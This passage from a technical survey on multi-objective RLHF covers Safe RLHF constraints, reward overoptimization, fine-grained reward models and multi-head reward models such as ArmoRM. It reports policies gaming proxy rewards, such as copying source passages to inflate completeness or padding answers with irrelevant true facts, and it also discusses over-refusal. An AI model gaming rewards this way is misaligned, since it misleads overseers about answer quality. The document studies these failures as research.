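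The GPT-4 harmlessness figure also contains cross-talk. Under GPT-4's instructions, a reply that was already safe "has to try to bring more helpful information", so a more helpful reply could earn a higher harmlessness score. The human count of harmful replies avoids that problem. But much of the evaluation set consisted of prompts about harmful subjects, so the results are weak evidence about over-refusal on ordinary requests.

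Some early replies were neither helpful nor harmless. When a tester asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer and then compared knives with guns. Dai and colleagues describe such replies as an intermediate state on the way to improving both qualities.

They also trained policies on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

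In theory, a constraint has no such advantage. For any fixed λ, the penalized objective is just a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a formula for the policy that maximizes this sum under a KL penalty. A developer who knew the final λ in advance could use it as a fixed weight and, with perfect optimization, get the same policy, at the same point on the Pareto front. The gains that Dai and colleagues measured must therefore come from the gaps between the seven fixed weights they tried or from the way λ changed during training.

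The benefit of separate labels is also hard to isolate. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared separate and single preference labels on three Alpaca models. With separate labels, the trained models' win rates over their starting points were 3 to 6 percentage points higher for helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points higher for harmlessness. But only the models with separate labels were trained under the constraint.

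### How closely the two scores stayed linked

Dai and colleagues plot reward against cost but give no correlation coefficient. In the *BeaverTails* data, Ji, Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety mark. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the two labels favored different replies in 53.83% of pairs in the same dataset. Unrelated labels would disagree on half the pairs, so this corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.08 between helpfulness and harmlessness.

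However, noisy labels make any real correlation look weaker than it is. If workers' errors on the two rankings are independent, the agreement rates in the *Safe RLHF* and *BeaverTails* papers imply an underlying correlation of roughly −0.2 to −0.3. But the errors may not be independent, because the workers saw the safety marks before they ranked helpfulness.

Strong links in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. Helpfulness and safety conflict when someone wants help with a crime, but a clear, accurate answer about the risks of a drug may be both more helpful and safer.

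### What the multiplier does about the link

The covariance law from the first section shows how a constraint handles such a link. For one small step on R − λC, the changes in the two parts are approximately

$$\Delta R \approx \eta\,[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,C)], \qquad \Delta C \approx \eta\,[\mathrm{Cov}(R,C) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(C)].$$

Suppose that more helpful replies tend to be more harmful, so the reward R and the cost C have a positive covariance. When the multiplier λ, which is the weight on cost relative to reward, equals Cov(R,C)/Var(C), training changes the reward while the cost stays constant. Feedback moves λ to this value, and adjusts it again when the covariances shift during training.

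The correlation between reward and cost makes the policy learn more slowly, as in the accuracy and brevity example. If the correlation is 0.3, the policy keeps about 95% of the helpfulness it could have gained without the limit over the same KL distance. The constraint sets a minimum level of safety, but it doesn't remove the covariance, which still determines how much helpfulness is lost.

The same λ also applies to every prompt. It may be too small to keep the harm score from rising on requests where helpfulness and harm are closely tied, and larger than necessary on others. The average score can then stay at the limit while harm increases on some kinds of requests and decreases on others.

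A limit has one clear advantage over a fixed reward for harmlessness, which is that λ shrinks once the policy is safe enough, so further caution earns little. This weakens the incentive behind the over-refusal that Bai and colleagues saw. Dai and colleagues found that the third round of training mostly maintained harmlessness instead of increasing it.

### When several proxies wear out together

A limit can also protect a score from overoptimization. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with GPT-2 and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model wrote the next line of a conversation, and two rewards compared it with the real one. METEOR measured the match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward used a classifier to check whether both lines had the same purpose, such as asking a question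 or giving information.

The researchers averaged several other automatic measures of wording and diversity into an evaluation score, which stood in for human judgment. When they trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose at first and later fell in both cases. They call the reward value where the evaluation score peaks the proxy point, because beyond it the reward stops being a useful proxy for quality.

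To find the best combination, they plotted the evaluation score against both rewards and fitted a smooth surface to the data. The surface's highest point differed from the two proxy points found separately, and training toward it gave better results than training toward the separate points.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the points can differ. Suppose quality is highest when rewards a and b both equal 2, and falls with the squared distance from that point:

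$$Q = -(a-2)^2 - (b-2)^2.$$

If training on a alone also raises b by half as much, then b = a/2 and quality peaks at a = 2.4. At that point a is too high, but the improvement in b still makes up for it. Training on b alone likewise gives a peak at b = 2.4, so a developer who used both results as targets would overshoot on both. If training on a instead lowered b by half as much, quality would peak too early, at a = 0.8.

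The experiment only partly supports this account. The best joint point lies on a fitted surface, and no single run reached it. Moskovitz and colleagues also studied only one pair of rewards, so they didn't test how the joint point moves as the correlation changes.

### Floors and exact targets

Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as constraints on both rewards. Their two best methods kept the policy as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while meeting these constraints. One used inequality constraints, which required each reward to be at least its proxy point, and the other used equality constraints, which required each reward to match it.

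The difference matters when training on one reward also raises another. Suppose intent has reached its target but METEOR hasn't. Under an inequality, the weight on intent can't fall below zero, so training on METEOR can keep raising intent if the two are positively correlated. Under an equality, the weight on intent can become negative, which pushes intent back down.

In the experiment, the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point under the inequality constraints. With equality constraints, both rewards stayed close to their targets and the final evaluation score was slightly higher. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest the overshoot may explain the difference in score. For a harm limit, an inequality is enough, since replies that are safer than required still satisfy it.

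Both methods beat the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and the equality method remained more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. But setting the targets 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and setting them 10% too high brought overoptimization back.

### Newer constraints

Researchers have since applied the same method to other goals. *LACONIC* (2026) maximizes task reward while limiting the average response length across all questions, so the model can write longer responses to hard problems and shorter ones to easy problems. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the weights on the main reward and all the constraints add up to one. This lets an urgent constraint dominate training without making the updates unstable, but raising the weight on one constraint leaves less for the rest. Lu and Jiang include a Lagrangian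 method among the algorithms they compare.

Other work uses stricter limits, because a limit on average cost can still allow very harmful replies. An average of −3, for example, could come from 90% of replies at −5 and 10% at +15. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that address this. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off helpfulness against harm during text generation.

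Any such limit applies to the cost model's scores, so it protects users only as far as those scores are right. In Safe RLHF, the cost model distinguished safe from unsafe replies with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports cases where the cost model disagreed sharply with experts because it penalized particular terms regardless of context. A policy under a strict limit would then avoid even harmless uses of those terms.

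### Changing the replies instead of the weights

Li and colleagues tried to weaken the link between helpfulness and harmlessness by changing the training data. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As they raised the share of pairs with conflicting labels from 0 to 90%, the Pareto front got worse for both aims, but removing the conflicts narrowed the range of trade-offs the weights could produce. They therefore had the model write new replies that were better than both originals on both aims, and trained on those. This raised average rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness over the baseline methods.

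OpenAI used a related idea in GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced training that rewarded a correct choice between answering and refusing. Their method scores each reply's helpfulness h and safety s between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low. The policy can get more by explaining the refusal or offering a safe alternative, since the helpfulness score also counts indirect help. Such replies resemble the explained refusals that Bai and colleagues wanted but had too little data to teach.

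The product of the helpfulness and safety scores applies to each reply separately, so a policy can't make up for a dangerous answer by being extra safe elsewhere, as it can when the limit applies only to the average. But the product doesn't enforce a minimum safety score. A fully helpful reply with a borderline safety score of 0.6 earns 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 earned by a perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

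Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of safety training on otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies safer for requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and kept safety about the same for clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose in all three groups, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. Bare refusals got the lowest mark on that scale, and refusals that offered safety advice or alternatives got higher marks, so much of the gain probably reflects better refusals. Graders scored helpfulness only for safe replies, so the two averages covered different sets of replies.

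In a separate test, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The experiment changed the example answers as well as the reward, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores. The new model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues judged the additional failures likely to be less severe.

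## Three reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness

In Safe RLHF, workers' safety marks could still influence their helpfulness rankings. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) separated the parts more fully in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their workers marked three kinds of error in long answers, under a rule that no stretch of text could count as both irrelevant and false, and a separate network learned to detect each kind. The researchers trained a language model on the three scores, varied one weight, then removed each score in turn, and found large cross-effects. The model, T5-large, is tiny by current standards, but few later papers report cross-effects so fully.

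### How workers marked the errors

The questions came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two right answers, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. The model received each question with relevant Wikipedia passages and had to write an answer that included useful background. Wu and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked the errors in its answers to other questions.

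| Sub-reward | What workers marked | Unit scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Factuality | Claims that the passages contradict or don't support | Sentence | +1 or −1 |
| Completeness | Information in the passages that the answer should have included | Whole answer | Any number |

Workers checked facts only in text they had not already marked as having a relevance error, so a false and irrelevant remark counted only as irrelevant. This kept one bad phrase from lowering two scores. Pairs of workers agreed on 83% of sentence parts for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality and 85% of answers for completeness.

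Each reward model was a separate copy of Longformer, a network built for long texts. The passages were part of the factuality model's input but not the relevance model's, and the factuality model's training skipped sentences whose only errors concerned relevance. To train the completeness model, the researchers ranked answers by how well the passage sentences each answer drew on matched those behind a worker's corrected answer, so the completeness score was tied to the use of passages from the start.

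### Changing only the relevance weight

During training, an answer's reward was the sum of the relevance scores for its sentence parts, the factuality scores for its sentences and its completeness score, each multiplied by a weight, minus a KL penalty. The default weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The researchers then changed the relevance weight and left the other two alone:

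| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of sentence parts or sentences that the reward model judged free of error. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 improved relevance by 0.124 but lowered factuality by 0.056 and completeness by 0.370. It also shortened the answers by a quarter.

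Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalizes background information, so the policy answers directly and quotes less from the passages. The answers had been factual and complete because of the quoted text.

The scoring rule shows how a small change in weight could have this effect. Suppose the policy copies a true but irrelevant sentence with two parts. It earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight for each part. Ignoring completeness and the KL penalty, the net reward is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. Copying such a sentence therefore lowers the reward at the default weight but raises it at the lowest one.

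### Removing one reward at a time

The weight experiment gives one row of a cross-effect table. For the other rows, the researchers retrained the policy, leaving out one reward each time, and tested it on a different set of questions. In the next table, Rouge measures how much wording an answer shares with a human-written one.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length (tokens) |
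|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Its answers scored very high on completeness because they contained so much of the source text. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, the policy recited the history of the salvage and gave the total cost of the disaster twice.

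Without the factuality reward, the policy gave short answers that scored highest on relevance, but it ignored the passages and often hallucinated. For example, it said that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion. In the passages, that figure covers the whole disaster, including compensation for victims and scrapping the ship.

Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and mostly factual but left out useful information. Removing this reward had the smallest effect, even on completeness, which fell by 0.143. Removing the factuality reward lowered completeness by 0.443. The factuality reward had a larger weight, but its effect on completeness was almost twice as large even per unit of weight.

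Lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 raised factuality, yet removing the relevance reward altogether lowered it from 0.825 to 0.771. This apparent contradiction may arise because the table reports the share of sentences without errors, whereas training maximized the sum of the scores for every sentence. Answers were longer without the relevance reward. If sentences were about the same length with and without it, the longer answers probably earned nearly 50% more factuality reward in total, despite having a larger share of errors.

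### One cause behind three scores

All three scores depend on how much passage text an answer uses. Call that amount c, and suppose that each score is

$$r_i = a_i c + e_i,$$

where a is negative for relevance and positive for factuality and completeness, and the e terms are independent of c and of each other. The covariance of any two scores is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = a_i a_j \mathrm{Var}(c).$$

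By the covariance law, rewarding relevance lowers the other two scores, while rewarding factuality raises completeness and vice versa. Perfect labels and separate networks wouldn't change this. The rule against overlapping errors stops workers from penalizing the same words twice, but they can still correctly mark a copied sentence as bad for relevance and good for factuality.

If the e terms were zero, the three weights would together control only how much text the policy copies. The experiments suggest that they control more than this. The policy trained without the factuality reward scored 0.640 on factuality and the one with the highest relevance weight scored 0.760, although their answers were similar in length (78 and 75 tokens). The two policies were tested on different questions, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the default policy's factuality scores on the two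 sets differed by only 0.009. The factuality reward seems to have made answers more accurate as well as longer.

Some of the gains in factuality may be less useful than they look. More than 80% of the factual errors workers marked were in direct answers to the question, and few were in the background. If an answer is one false sentence, adding three true sentences from the passages raises its factuality from zero to 75%, but the reader still gets the wrong answer.

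### Which scores came from people

Except for Rouge and length, every score in the two experiments came from the reward models used to train the policy. On new answers, the relevance model agreed with workers' labels 69.6% of the time and the factuality model 77.8%. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. The researchers read 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all 20 concerned background information, the same kind of text that the policy added or dropped as the weights changed.

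Human evaluators judged only the policy with default weights, on 200 test questions. They found fewer relevance and factual errors in its answers than in those of a policy trained on workers' overall preferences. They rated its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. This is good evidence that the three rewards worked together at the default setting, but it doesn't confirm the size of the cross-effects. For those, the nearest thing to a human check is that the researchers themselves read 30 examples at the three relevance weights and found that 24 followed the pattern in the scores.

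### Averaging specialized models

Wu and colleagues had to train a new policy for every set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid this by training one policy per reward and averaging the policies' parameters. With two policies, the user chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, and the mixed model's parameters are

$$\theta = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2.$$

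Averaging the two policies works because both start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues found that, on each reward, the averaged policy usually scores at least as well as a straight line between the two policies' scores would predict.

In one experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B to summarize news, using one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The area was 0.367 for averaged models and 0.340 for policies trained separately on many weightings. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging the models from two training runs thus gave almost the same choice of trade-offs as training a separate policy for each weighting, though changing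 λ still changes both scores.

λ also isn't the same thing as the importance a user gives to a reward. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, found that the best mixing coefficients depend on the prompt, and differ between safe and risky requests even for a user with fixed priorities. Setting the coefficients equal to the user's stated priorities lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility.

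### Building the weights into preference training

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended direct preference optimization to several rewards. Their method still trains one policy per weighting, but without reinforcement learning. It uses pairs of answers ranked on one objective, k, and reward models for the others. For each pair, let Δ mean the preferred answer's value minus the rejected one's, and let ℓ be the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to give an answer. The loss is

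$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta\ell - \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\Delta r_j}{w_k}\right).$$

If people prefer the first answer but the factuality model favors the second, the factuality term makes the policy shift less toward the first. At the optimum, the expression in brackets equals the difference in reward k, so that

$$\beta\,\Delta\ell = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta r_j.$$

This is also the best policy for reinforcement learning on the weighted sum with a KL penalty. In theory, then, the method changes the resources needed for training but not the cross-talk.

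Zhou and colleagues tested it on the question-answering data from Wu and colleagues, with LLaMA-7B in place of T5-large. They trained policies at four weightings of factuality against overall preference, and the resulting front was better than that of reinforcement learning at a similar KL distance. Giving factuality more weight didn't greatly reduce the overall preference score. On this task each policy took 9.4 GPU hours to train, compared with 34 for reinforcement learning. The scores again came from reward models, including the original factuality model.

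When they moved to three objectives, they again had to deal with copied passages, which improve both factuality and completeness. They worried that relevance, factuality and completeness would therefore amount to only two objectives. They ran that combination and a second one that replaced completeness with overall preference. Some of their policies did learn to copy passages when factuality or completeness had most of the weight, the same shortcut that had appeared with a different base model and training method.

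### When background facts come from memory

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a project at Meta, used three similar rewards for questions that come without passages. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and compared them with web search results. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, the reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the base model's answer}].$$

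The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third, which depends on a language model's judgment of overall quality, is meant to keep the answer relevant. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Rewards used | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
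| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both but made the answers worse overall, because the policy learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

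The relevance reward changed how the other two interacted. Adding the detail reward raised precision by 4.8 points without the relevance reward, but the same detail weight lowered precision by one point with it. This is probably because general facts could no longer easily raise both scores. A cross-effect measured with one set of rewards may therefore have the opposite sign with another. The win rates were based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the study had no human evaluation.

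### Moving one part while the others stay fixed

Newer methods give users much wider control over the mix. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) train an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, for each objective. They train the adapters together under many mixtures, using the same weights to set both the mixture and the reward, so a user can later choose any mixture without more training.

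On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weight from one end to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.931 and average harmlessness by 1.982. The most responsive comparable method changed them by 0.300 and 0.379. An even mixture also beat all ten policies trained at fixed weights on both scores, so training the adapters together improved the available trade-offs. But ten of the eleven settings tested lay on the method's own Pareto front, so moving between those ten still raised one score at the expense of the other.

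Other researchers steer a model by changing its hidden states as it writes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes how setting a second trait can partly undo the first, and reports that making the steering directions orthogonal solves this. *ORBIT* (2026), which also uses orthogonal directions, warns that average scores can hide one trait improving at the expense of others. When steering two traits on Llama-3.2-3B, its method improved both in 57% of cases, compared with 17% for an earlier method. This doesn't test whether one trait can be changed while the other stays fixed.

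Chang, Schnabel and colleagues ran that second test in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025). They asked models to rewrite texts and used formulas to measure attributes such as reading difficulty and formality. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text without mentioning formality, the text became more formal too. The two formulas allow either attribute to change alone, so they didn't force both to rise together.

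They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning to change either reading difficulty or formality and leave the other alone. The reward penalized the distance between the requested result and the actual one, which combines the error in the requested attribute with the unwanted change in the other. The next table reports the error relative to the size of the requested change, and the unwanted change relative to the size of the change the model made. Lower is better in every column.

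| Training reward | Total error | Error in requested attribute | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Requested attribute only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Side effect only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Both | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding only the requested change more than doubled the side effect, and rewarding only the lack of side effects made the requested change much less accurate. The full reward cut the total error by 60% but left the side effect slightly above the base model's. The base model's figure is misleadingly low because it copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested change. This copying disappeared after training.

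Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes. Before training, side effects were larger when a request went against the usual link between them, such as harder but less formal text, than when it followed the link (0.330 vs. 0.216). After training, the two figures were almost equal (0.317 and 0.322), which they take as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed almost entirely because side effects grew for requests that followed the link.

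## Many named attributes scored by one network: HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM

Wu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their three scores. This takes more compute as the number of attributes grows, so developers often attach many reward heads to one network and name each head after an attribute, such as "correctness" or "safety". Two projects from 2024 show how separate the scores from such heads are. HelpSteer2 is a set of human ratings for five attributes, and ArmoRM is a reward model with 19 heads. Both are public, and researchers have kept building on them.

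### Five ratings for each answer

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset made for Nvidia, uses ratings from about 1,000 people in the US. They rated answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 4, separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and the team kept the three sets of marks that agreed best. The final dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. An earlier version, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), had one rater per answer.

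| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Variance shared with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 25% |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 3% |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.4% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variance in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. Correctness leaves only about 11% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained, and some of that is noise. Verbosity and complexity explain almost none of the variance in helpfulness.

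The first HelpSteer dataset already had this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7%, so the other three added only 0.3 percentage points.

### Why helpfulness and correctness agree so closely

Part of the link is surely real, since a wrong answer is rarely useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the link grew stronger because newer models almost always write coherently, so an answer's helpfulness now depends on its factual accuracy. Some of the rise is also statistical, because helpfulness marks vary more in HelpSteer2. If the part that correctness can't predict had stayed the same size, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation from 0.853 to about 0.92.

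The definitions overlap too. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it includes correctness. Correctness includes completeness, and a top score requires the answer to carry out the task fully. Helpfulness and correctness scores can still differ. In one example from the guidelines, a yes-or-no question gets the answers "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." Both score 4 for correctness, but the longer one scores 3 for helpfulness.

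A halo effect is the remaining possibility, and the agreement figures allow a rough check. After filtering, raters agreed with each other at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging three such raters' scores gives a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' errors on the two attributes were independent, the correlation between the averaged scores would be at most about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The actual correlation is 0.943, which suggests that raters who overrated an answer's helpfulness also tended to overrate its correctness. A halo effect would cause this, but so would a missed factual error, which would make both scores too high.

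Asking raters about the parts can also change their overall mark. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters who first checked answers for specific errors with raters who only judged overall quality. The first group's overall marks correlated more strongly with each type of error. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model classified the reasons people gave for preferring one response to another. Qualities close to the five attributes came up more often (90.1%) than style (5.9%) or sycophancy (1.4%). But people may not notice a halo effect in their own judgments, so their stated reasons can't rule one out. That would take a controlled test like those researchers have run on AI judges.

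### From correlated ratings to a trained policy

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings, the smaller one based on Llama 3 70B. Each model has one head per attribute. To train policies, they combined three of the five scores:

$$s = 0.65\,r_{\text{helpful}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.45\,r_{\text{coherent}}.$$

The covariance law implies that the separate weights give little separate control here. If a policy's answers to each prompt varied in the same way as the human ratings, about 50% of the upward push on helpfulness would come from the correctness weight and 43% from helpfulness's own weight. Holding correctness constant would reduce the helpfulness gain available at the same KL distance to a third.

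The training results only partly follow the label correlations. In one run, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimization on pairs chosen by helpfulness alone. The policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models favor true answers over false ones, rose from 0.603 to 0.632. They attribute the gain to the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness, since the more helpful answer was usually also the more correct one. In another run, they used reinforcement learning on the combined score, in which correctness has the largest weight, and TruthfulQA fell to 0.563. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the policy drifted in a way that made it worse at them.

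The two runs used different algorithms and data, so they don't isolate the effect of the correctness weight. But they show that training on a reward that includes "correctness" can lower a standard measure of truthfulness, even when the helpfulness and correctness labels are almost the same.

### Nineteen heads on a frozen network

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team mostly at the University of Illinois, introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a reward model whose scores people could break down into parts. If 60% of a response's score came from its length, a developer should be able to see that and remove length's contribution.

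ArmoRM is built on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 network that had already been trained to predict human preferences. It adds 19 linear heads, fitted to ratings from eight datasets. Five heads were trained on the first HelpSteer, five on general ratings by GPT-4, five on ratings of code, one on safety labels and three on other quality scores. Two heads are called helpfulness, one trained on human ratings and the other on GPT-4's. The team kept both because the human raters and GPT-4 had followed different instructions.

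Freezing the network rules out one source of cross-talk. Fitting one head can't change the features the other heads use, as it could when Nvidia trained its five heads. The scores can still be correlated, because the features vary together and so do the ratings.

A small gating network combines the 19 scores. It takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to one, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a math problem. It was trained on about a million comparisons between responses.

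Most of the heads also favored wordy answers. A weighted sum with non-negative weights would have inherited this bias, so the team first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

They chose each λ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity across one dataset, UltraFeedback. The correlation needn't be zero among a policy's own answers to a single prompt. The subtraction also leaves in place anything else that two scores have in common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a single bias, such as a preference for length, can redirect optimization toward other features correlated with it.

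ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. An ordinary preference model built on the same network scored 83.6, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3. These results are good evidence for the combined score but little evidence about the individual heads, because the gate can give a poor head almost no weight.

The gate's weights are also hard to interpret. If two heads give nearly the same scores, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the total, so the comparisons give almost no information about the right split. For example, a weight of 0.4 on honesty might have worked just as well on truthfulness. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for inspecting reward models, adds that no single direction in the network represents ArmoRM's overall score, because the gate changes the weights with every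 prompt.

### Testing the heads one at a time

The most direct test of the 19 heads is weak evidence because it comes from one person's 2026 forum post, which the forum automatically rejected. The author scored 1,600 responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and found that 25 of the 171 pairs of heads had rank correlations above 0.7. But the heads' coefficient vectors were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap between these vectors accounted for only 28% of the variation in the correlations.

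That combination is plausible because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional hidden state are almost always close to orthogonal. The scores can correlate anyway, because ArmoRM's network had already learned to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and signs of general quality probably make up much of the information every head uses. Making the coefficient vectors more orthogonal would do little to reduce that correlation. The next section covers a different method, which trains the scores themselves to be uncorrelated.

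The author also selected HelpSteer2 pairs in which the human scores differed by at least two points on one attribute and by at most one on each of the others. The verbosity head correctly ranked 95% of the pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, and the complexity head correctly ranked 86% of those that differed mainly in complexity. On the pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67% of the time, less often than the heads labeled safety and harmlessness in the post, which were each right 71% of the time.

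This last result is weak evidence. The gap is eight pairs out of 200. Pairs of answers that differ greatly in helpfulness but not in correctness are rare in this dataset, and rating errors may have produced many of them. More seriously, the head names in the post don't match those in the ArmoRM paper, which lists a single safety head and none for harmlessness, engagement, relevance or depth. Some of the labels must be wrong, so it is unclear which heads beat the helpfulness head. The count of correlated pairs doesn't depend on the names, but it pools answers to different prompts, while training depends on how scores vary among answers to the same prompt.

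A stronger study, *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used RM-Bench to test heads trained on HelpSteer2. RM-Bench includes pairs of responses in the same style that differ in key information. A good correctness head should score the better response higher, and the complexity and verbosity heads should score both the same. The next table gives the better response's score minus the other's, averaged over these pairs, with the variance in brackets.

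| Head | Attribute ratings only | Trained jointly with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.43 (0.62) |
| Correctness | 0.00 (1.55) | 0.43 (0.68) |
| Coherence | 0.07 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.41) |
| Complexity | 0.17 (1.29) | −0.02 (0.11) |
| Verbosity | 0.00 (0.55) | 0.01 (0.08) |

The correctness head trained only on attribute ratings scored the better and worse responses about the same on average. The two style heads gave very different scores to the two responses in individual pairs that were supposed to match in style.

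### When sharing features helps

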